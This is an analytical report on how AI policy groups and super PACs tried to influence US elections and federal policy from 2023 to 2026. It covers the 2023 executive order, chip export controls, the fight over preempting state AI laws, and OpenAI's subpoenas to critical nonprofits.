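Leading the Future spent more on Graham's Senate race than on any other in the general election, $4.8 million by Stan's count. The three Republican Senate candidates whom the Alliance for a Better Future backed in Maine, Michigan and Iowa also lost, as did all six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed and all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. Gage counts the two groups' results as 11 for 11, but Husted was on both lists, so they opposed ten people.

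Win rates like these can mislead because they don't account for how much a group spent on each race. The Democrats Public First backed did well in November, but its Democratic arm had spent 81% of its money on Bores. It spent about $1.4 million, less than 8%, on the races that Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks won, and Transformer lists no spending by it on Wiener.

Many of Leading the Future's victories were in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. White describes this as a deliberate strategy of giving small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and improve the group's record. She found the same pattern among crypto groups in 2024, when one group endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90% chance of winning.

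White's headline result was that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of 12 competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing-side total was crypto spending on one Senate race in Ohio, so the comparison is very weak evidence about AI spending.

### Why the results do not show that the money worked

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress. Nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Many of them might have lost even if no one had run advertisements about AI, especially since groups trying to defeat candidates have good reason to pick vulnerable ones.

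The results for the two main networks fit this explanation. All five Democrats in the table won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. If voters had mainly been choosing between positions on AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done clearly better than Leading the Future's. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks supported different candidates, the Democrat won with Leading the Future's backing.

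Jimmy Gomez of California is the exception among the ten because he is a Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, so the swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat. His loss is the best single piece of evidence that the group's money mattered, but an incumbent can lose one race for many other reasons. A proper test would compare the swing in districts where these groups advertised with the swing in similar districts where they didn't.

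AI and data centres mattered to voters. Gage reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% said they were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This makes it harder to credit the super PACs with the results, because people who were already angry about a data centre near their home needed no persuading. The forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* found that most of the networks' advertising doesn't mention AI and focuses on health care, the cost of living and corruption. Such advertising may help a candidate win, but a win would not show what voters think of AI rules.

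### Deterrence or liability

The money may always have been meant to deter legislation more than to win seats. A legislator who expects an $8 million attack may quietly drop an AI bill without the group having to spend anything. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving to candidates because of this fear. He had seen crypto money shape most candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want AI companies to repeat it. Public First presents itself as the remedy. When it announced its $80 million, Carson promised that no official who backed AI safeguards would "stand alone".

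The Bores race gives this argument some support. Bores, a state legislator who had helped write a prominent AI law, ran for Congress and lost after a super PAC spent heavily against him, even though his allies spent nearly twice as much. Other state legislators will have noticed. But the threat did not stop Lasher from campaigning on AI safety in the same primary, or other Democrats from running on it that summer. Any legislators it did deter would be almost impossible to identify, because there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

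Others claim instead that industry money became a liability. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman withdrew a gift. Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats also suggests it doubted its help would be welcome in close races, though it may simply have thought helping likely winners was better value.

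Guardrails Alliance wants AI money to hurt the candidates who take it, so its view of the results is not neutral, but its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, set a test before the election. She told Curi the election would show whether candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly understand the money as a central reason. Such candidates did lose most of the close races. It remains unproven that people saw the money as a central reason, since there are many other possible explanations for Republican losses in November 2026.

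Both claims may be right, but about different elections. A few million dollars can matter a great deal in a primary, where few people vote and the candidates often agree on most things. In a general election, party loyalty decides most votes, and an opponent can campaign against a candidate's unpopular donor. If so, the threat is most serious for incumbents in safe seats, whose main risk of losing is in a primary.

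The crypto industry's experience suggests that lawmakers' fear of election spending can fade. In 2024, Fairshake's backers boasted that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. In 2026, Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race despite the $64 million the industry spent to stop him, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

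## Three tests of influence on federal policy

A group has influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Three federal policies make reasonable tests because their dates, texts and main actors are mostly public: President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the limits on chip sales to China, and the attempts to block state AI laws.

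### What would count as evidence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) describes three methods political scientists use to measure influence. Process tracing follows a proposal step by step from the group to the official to the decision. It tends to understate influence, because much lobbying happens in private and a researcher who finds no trace of a step may conclude it never happened. Comparing the outcome with what each group wanted tends to overstate influence, because a group can get its way for other reasons, such as public opinion. Researchers can also ask people who was influential, but the answers measure reputation. Lobbyists exaggerate their impact to please their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and officials like to say that nobody influenced them.

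Dür recommends combining methods so that their errors partly cancel out. He also warns that a group that loses can still have had influence, if its opponents would otherwise have won something worse.

For a single decision, matching text is useful evidence when the shared wording or number is unusual, but weak evidence when half the field was proposing the same thing. Testimony is most convincing from an official who gains nothing by giving it, and a lawmaker who changes sides is stronger evidence than one who agreed all along. Timing can rule a group out but can't show that it mattered. *Policy Influence* (Rich 2009) describes how a Senate aide in 1971 received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute, days after the Senate had voted on the programme. The institute had deliberately held the paper back. The aide was frustrated enough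 to help found the Heritage Foundation, which made informing Congress's decisions its central aim.

Even good evidence that a think tank was involved in a policy doesn't show what would have happened without it. E-International Relations' *Rethinking the Role and Influence* gives the example of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan's adviser Martin Anderson said that "every successful policy idea has a hundred mothers and fathers." Reagan acknowledged the help of a small think tank called High Frontier, but he also had the advice of the whole defence establishment.

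Think tank directors credit their own institutes with substantial influence, according to Western University. Donald Abelson, a political scientist there, concluded in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that think tanks have less influence than their visibility suggests. Rich adds that rapid growth in the number of think tanks has made influence harder to achieve, which should apply to AI policy too.

Citations are a popular measure of influence, and CSET has used them. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited documents based on scientific research, the documents came most often from think tanks. But congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. A citation may therefore show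 only that a committee found support for something it already wanted to do.

Research on AI policy groups in particular is limited and mostly about reputation. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the AI safety community with the spread of national AI safety institutes and international summits, and attributes this success partly to the community's numerical tests of AI models, since policymakers tend to trust numbers. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a 2024 ethnographic study of the same community by Ahmed and colleagues noted that a relatively small group had outsized influence on policy. Neither finding identifies a federal decision that would have gone differently without the community.

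### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. Until the department chose other criteria, this rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

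The Washington Examiner reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff at an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected the following week. He knew roughly when the order would come out, so RAND clearly had good access, but a chief executive has reason to tell staff that their work matters.

The other main account comes from an opponent, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2024 he wrote to Matheny demanding details of RAND's role. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on the section about safety and security. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both sides had the biases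 Dür describes, since Cruz wanted to discredit the order and had reason to exaggerate RAND's part in it, while RAND was under attack and had reason to play it down.

Cruz also made the checkable claim that Biden's order captured all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had given Congress. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) listed them for a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 41 days before Biden signed the order.

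| RAND's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations a second; planned customer checks only for foreigners | Partial |
| Developers of models above a threshold, perhaps 10^26 operations, must guard them against theft | Required developers above 10^26 operations to report how they guard them | Partial, with the same threshold |
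| Independent assessors must review models before training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report safety test results, with no approval needed | Very little |
| Companies and government should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Included no safe harbour in the reporting rules | None |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, must know their customers | Started a framework to encourage sellers to screen customers | Partial |
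| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening, and told agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from sellers that follow the framework | Partial |

Cruz was wrong about "all six", since only four of RAND's recommendations have a recognisable counterpart in the order, usually a weaker one. The order leaves out the most demanding one, a review that could stop a model's release. The order's rule on computing clusters was also looser than RAND's. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have reached the order's threshold only if each chip performed 10^16 operations a second, several times what the best chips of 2023 could do.

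The 10^26 threshold is the best textual evidence of RAND's influence, because it appears in both documents and no engineering principle requires that round number. Alstott told the senators that the threshold was several times higher than the computing used for any previous AI system, so when Biden signed the order, the general reporting rule applied to companies' plans but not to any finished model.

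The shared number does not show who thought of it. An order this long takes months to write, so the September testimony probably repeated advice RAND had already given in private. It might also have reflected what RAND knew about the draft. Alstott had worked at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND. Experts from CSET and another Washington institution also testified at the hearing, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

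The strongest rival explanation is that the White House already employed people who shared RAND's views. Matheny had held senior technology posts there from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

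If officials wanted an order on AI safety and asked former colleagues for draft language, RAND affected the order's details more than its direction. Shaping the details is still influence, because whether a reporting rule starts at 10^25 or 10^26 operations determines which companies it covers.

Money explains less than critics suggest. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion, but dates it to October 2023, when the order was nearly finished. Cruz counted $16 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so about $5.5 million may have arrived earlier. Open Philanthropy had already backed Matheny years before, at CSET, so the 2023 gifts are unlikely to have changed his views.

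The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told agencies to revise or rescind the policies that followed from it. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed actions for the government and placed no binding obligations on developers, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A think tank can change an executive order by persuading a few officials, but the next president can quickly undo that work.

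Some of it survived. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 threshold, and the Biden-era AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Congress had approved up to $10 million in January to expand the institute, and that the Trump administration was embracing oversight policies it had once rejected. But later that month, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had helped persuade the president not to sign an order on AI.

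### Chip export controls and the GAIN AI Act

The Commerce Department first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, too early for most of the new groups to have been a cause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy and the AI Policy Institute did not exist yet, and Horizon was still placing its first fellows.

CSET is a more plausible candidate. According to the Washington Examiner, the news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. This is fairly good evidence of Buchanan's influence but weaker evidence of CSET's, because he did this work as a White House official. CSET can fairly claim to have prepared him for the job. The Examiner concedes that such ties don't prove a think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

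The rival explanation, that competition with China led to the chip restrictions, is very strong. That competition had been the main theme of the national security commission's 2021 report, and both parties took it seriously. A White House with no one from CSET would quite possibly have restricted chips anyway, though perhaps later or with different technical limits. Matheny's remark in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new controls adds little evidence of influence, because he didn't identify a provision that RAND changed.

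The GAIN AI Act is a better test of the newer groups' influence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Microsoft supported it. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

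Supporters of the GAIN AI Act tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, a sensible choice because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has happened in that bill (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026). The House passed its version without the act on September 10, by 231 votes to 196 (Akin Gump, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025). In the Senate, Armed Services Committee chairman Roger Wicker put the text into his own package of amendments. Sacks, who was still Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to take it out. The administration wanted to flood world markets with American chips, and the measure threatened its recent deals on chip sales to China (Akin Gump, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025).

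The Senate kept the amendment in the defense bill, which it passed in October by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote is weak evidence of support for the chip provision, since few senators would vote against the military's annual bill because of one amendment. Wicker's decision to include the text, against the wishes of a White House of his own party, is better evidence. But the public record doesn't show that an AI policy group persuaded him. Banks was already a critic of Nvidia's business in China, his office had hosted a Horizon fellow whose role it would not discuss, and Microsoft buys enormous numbers of chips and would have gained directly from priority access to them.

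In early December, House and Senate negotiators left the measure out of the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) and Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* both credited Nvidia. Claims about Nvidia's influence deserve the same scepticism as claims about RAND's. The House had never adopted the measure and the White House opposed it, so it might have failed without Nvidia's lobbying. But Nvidia may have helped persuade the White House to oppose it months earlier, in which case its most important lobbying happened before the bill reached the negotiators.

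Nextgov's sources expected a separate measure on investment in Chinese technology to stay in the bill, which suggests that Congress was not simply unwilling to confront China. The GAIN AI Act is therefore more likely to have failed because of its particular opponents. Nvidia's lobbying budget alone is a poor explanation, though. Dür cites an American project covering 98 policy issues, in which a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success and businesses did only slightly better than other groups. An ally in the White House probably mattered more than a larger budget.

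Supporters of the GAIN AI Act may have won part of the policy they wanted despite losing the vote. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said that the Trump administration had put the bill's core principles into a January 2026 rule on exports of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. This is the sponsor's own account, however, and the same announcement says that the act "passed the Senate", which is true only of the defense bill that contained it. People who want strict controls may not count the rule as a victory, because putting American buyers first still allows sales to China afterwards.

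Banks now supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write the H200 rule into law. Transport Topics reported that other critics of China planned to seek tighter limits through a bill called the SAFE Act.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, the most lopsided defeat in the three cases. AI policy groups of nearly every kind except the pro-development ones had campaigned for its removal.

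Opposition to the clause was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz, who had led the effort to keep a version of it, voted to remove it once he knew he would lose. The important change came from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She had agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and add exceptions, including for child safety, but about a day later she abandoned the compromise and pressed ahead with the amendment to delete the whole clause.

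Blackburn's reversal is the clearest change of position in these cases. She said that states should keep their powers until Congress had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Tennessee also has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, which is important to Nashville's music industry. Child-safety advocates and the music industry are therefore more likely to have influenced her vote than AI think tanks or groups worried about catastrophe.

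Other opponents of the clause had influence where AI groups had little. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop it. So did 40 state attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of state legislators. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene attacked it as a gift to technology companies and an insult to the states.

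These Republicans mattered because Democrats could not remove the clause by themselves. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so Democrats needed at least four Republican votes. A Republican senator has much more reason to listen to a governor of the same party than to a nonprofit with donors from the effective altruism movement. The Republican governors, attorneys general and populists would have objected even without the AI groups. If they hadn't, the clause would probably have survived in some form.

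The industry tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill and with support from Sacks. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) reported that Republican leaders had dropped the idea despite intense pressure from the White House.

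Americans for Responsible Innovation had opposed this attempt too. Its own account, MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, is unusually modest and credits a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. That praise fits the other evidence, although praising allies can also make a campaign look broad. The group's most useful work may have been helping such people act together, which rarely leaves a public record.

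The same negotiators considered the GAIN AI Act and preemption for the same defense bill in the same week. Sacks wanted the chip measure out and preemption in, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the reverse. The negotiators left both out. This could simply reflect a tendency to leave disputed provisions out of a bill that has to pass, so the December result is weak evidence for anyone's influence, including that of the governors and parents who cared about state laws and not about chip sales. The July vote is better evidence, because senators had to take out something the House had already approved.

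Trump then acted alone, through an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the opponents kept what they had won in Congress, but they now had to defend it in court as well. In the order, Trump also asked for a bill that would override state laws but leave child-safety laws alone. That exception matches what child-safety advocates had demanded in the summer, but it doesn't reflect the concerns of groups worried about catastrophic risk.

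In 2026 the debate shifted from whether to block state laws to what Congress would offer in return. In March, Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which ethanelasky describes as overriding state laws and opposed to AI safety. Her vote in July 2025 was evidently an objection to preemption without federal rules of her choosing, so opponents of preemption could not count on her as a permanent ally.

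AI groups have a stronger claim to influence over the House negotiations. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause between the June draft and a later published version, and Public Knowledge, which had asked for a change like this, dropped its opposition. The groups had also spent years working out safety rules that sponsors could offer in exchange for limits on state laws.

Still, the sponsors had other reasons to compromise. Outside the budget process, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so any preemption bill needs some Democratic votes. Democrats would have demanded federal safeguards even if no think tank had drafted any. Much of Trump's populist base also favours regulating AI, as Kahn reported in May, which makes a simple ban on state laws harder to pass than it looked in early 2025.

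By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers in September. In November, ethanelasky thought Congress might pass a bipartisan AI safety bill in its next session. Such a bill could well include some preemption, so the states' victory may be temporary.

### How the evidence compares

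In the table, "strong" means that several independent kinds of evidence agree and that the policy would probably have been different without the group. "Moderate" means there is specific evidence, but another explanation fits it about as well. "Weak" means there is little evidence beyond the fact that the group wanted the result or worked for it.

| Case | Best evidence of influence | Grade | Strongest rival explanation |
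|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and the 2023 executive order | The shared 10^26 threshold, reported written drafts, and Matheny's remark before the order came out | Moderate for the details; weak for the decision to issue an order | Like-minded officials, some of them RAND's former colleagues, already wanted these rules |
| CSET, RAND and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Buchanan's reported role in the White House | Moderate for Buchanan; weak for the think tanks | Both parties already wanted to slow China's progress in AI |
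| AI policy groups and the GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The Senate included a measure that they supported | Weak | Banks and other critics of China wanted it anyway, and Microsoft stood to gain |
| AI policy groups and the defeat of preemption, 2025 | They campaigned in the winning coalition | Weak | Republican governors, child-safety advocates and populists had more influence over the Republicans whose votes mattered |
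| AI policy and digital-rights groups and the narrower preemption clause, 2026 | The text changed after their criticism, and Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill | Moderate | The sponsors needed votes from Democrats and from sceptical Republicans |

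## Political and legal pressure on the groups

The groups have acquired powerful opponents, even though their influence is often hard to prove. In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand private records from several nonprofits that had criticised it. The Trump administration has attacked the effective altruism movement, which helped start and fund many of the groups. Both mostly questioned who was behind the groups and said less about the rules the groups wanted.

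### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk sued OpenAI to stop it from changing from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees, filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Encode was also working on SB 53, the bill that became California's law on frontier AI. In early August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A subpoena can legally require evidence from people outside a lawsuit. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home at dinner time.

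At least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that The Midas Project had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and organised an open letter about the restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed.

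OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the demands to Encode so that people could judge them for themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted all nine:

| | What OpenAI demanded from Encode | Limited to Musk and his possible allies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Records of coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute on work concerning OpenAI | Yes |
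| 3 | Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Records of gifts, grants or loans from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance and structure | No |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Records of any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
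| 9 | Everything about the February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | Partly |

Kwon said that Encode had been one of the first outsiders to side with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode. Most of the demands fit that explanation. The demand for a full list of funders partly fits it, because Encode might not know the original source of money that came through intermediaries. But a full list would also have exposed every donor with no connection to Musk.

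The demand about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because OpenAI did not need documents about legislation to find out whether Musk was funding the groups. Kwon said that asking for "all" documents is standard, since the lawyers then negotiate a narrower request. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin disputes this and says that OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to waive the bill's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon says that OpenAI does such work, so the waiver would have covered it. OpenAI also reportedly asked another nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its records on two other California bills, one of which Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

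The groups denied any connection to Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Johnston told Field that The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The suspicion was more plausible for the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had given it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. However, the 2015 gift does not show that Musk was behind the institute's criticism of OpenAI a decade later.

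In August a judge said the court was reconsidering what it had allowed, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. On August 29 a magistrate judge blocked, until later in the case, further requests for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta or Zuckerberg had played in it (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The order undercut the ninth demand and parts of the second and third, but it did not settle whether OpenAI could ask about SB 53.

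OpenAI seems to have obtained very little information. Calvin says the company never replied to Encode's formal objection. In October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Kwon said that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the documents and refused to answer other requests. He added that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered and that the time for gathering evidence had ended. He offered no proof that Musk had funded Encode or The Midas Project.

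In May 2026, a judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accepting an advisory jury's verdict, reached in two hours, that he had sued too late, according to DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said there was "substantial" evidence for the jury's finding (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Because the verdict concerned only the timing of the suit, it did not establish who funded the nonprofits.

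After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance and every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that a group would face large legal fees whether it searched its records or asked a court to cancel the subpoena. He thought such demands might suit a fight between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits.

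The demands also threatened the groups' sources. The Midas Project's report drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and Johnston said that complying fully would in effect have meant handing over a list of every journalist and congressional office he had spoken to about the restructuring. Even if a group hands over nothing, people may be more careful about talking to it afterwards.

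Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step. The questions about Musk could pass for ordinary, if aggressive, litigation, but the demand for a lobbying opponent's records on a pending bill could not, whether or not OpenAI's lawyers meant it to intimidate. Some critics had no quarrel with the company. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called the tactics disturbing and said they strengthened the case for transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

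### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that Americans distrust AI because a network of effective altruist billionaires has paid to frighten them. He called this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its spending at $1 billion, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

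Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI catastrophe. She estimates that Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried have together given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. She concludes that the field is "top down" and not a grassroots movement.

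Her total is believable, since Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million by 2023 and Buterin's tokens had brought the Future of Life Institute more than $600 million. But money held in an institute's reserves has not yet been spent, and much of the rest paid for technical research, some of it at AI companies, so only part of the $1 billion can have gone to persuading anyone. Bankman-Fried's money also stopped when FTX collapsed.

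Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll is weak evidence for his claim because the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, and a single poll cannot show whether American opinion changed as the donations grew. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the issues the billionaires talk about.

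Sacks may be partly right about fear of catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophic risks increased that fear in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so donors who pay for such coverage could have some effect. But few of the billionaires he refers to are known for publicising the immediate harms, which worry people more than catastrophe does.

### The September 2026 statements

The administration's attacks became much louder in mid-September 2026, after prominent AI figures, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned about catastrophic risks. Trump compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. On September 14, he told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective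 altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the thinking behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemning the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which he said people had used to try to force the military into submission.

The slogans rest on the argument that if American developers slow down or spend their time complying with rules while Chinese developers carry on, the United States could lose its lead, and with it military and economic power. Forlini adds that the administration fears a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI shares have pushed up.

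This is a serious objection to an American pause, but a much weaker one to incident reports or outside audits, which would delay a large company very little. The dispute over the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers chips before Chinese ones, also weakens the objection. Sacks opposed the bill, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, an Open Philanthropy grantee, supported it. Supporters of such a bill are not obviously indifferent to competition with China.

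Critics reply that the label lets officials avoid the question of whether the danger is real. Adelstein argued that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". The label also fits some of its targets only loosely. Scribner notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has never identified as an effective altruist, although many of the company's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement. Knowing who funds a group cannot establish whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, though it is fair to ask about funding, particularly when several groups share a donor.

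### Whether public opinion moved

There is no sign that the campaign reassured people. Forlini reported on September 23 that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

The evidence does not establish that the attacks backfired. The campaign was just over a week old, and one poll result cannot show a change without an earlier answer to the same question. The leaders of the largest AI companies had also just issued their own warnings, which probably reached more people than a Pentagon slogan did, and anger about data centres was growing for separate reasons. A pollster could learn more by showing the administration's statements to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

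### Tax, congressional and foreign-funding inquiries

At least one institution that works on AI policy, RAND, has faced a congressional inquiry. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz demanded details of its role in President Biden's executive order. Cruz was then in the minority, so he had little power to compel an answer. The better-known inquiries of 2026 concern other kinds of nonprofits.

The House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing in February 2026 on foreign money in American nonprofits. Sutherland (2026), in *Written Testimony of Americans for Public Trust*, told the committee that five foreign charities had spent almost $2 billion on American policy fights, and that the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's organisations had given almost $700 million more to liberal groups. Most of the dozens of recipients she named were environmental or progressive organisations, and none works mainly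 on AI. Her list includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Campaign Legal Center, but she did not mention their work on AI. She also noted that federal law does not forbid foreigners from funding policy advocacy through nonprofits, so a foreign gift to an AI think tank would normally be legal.

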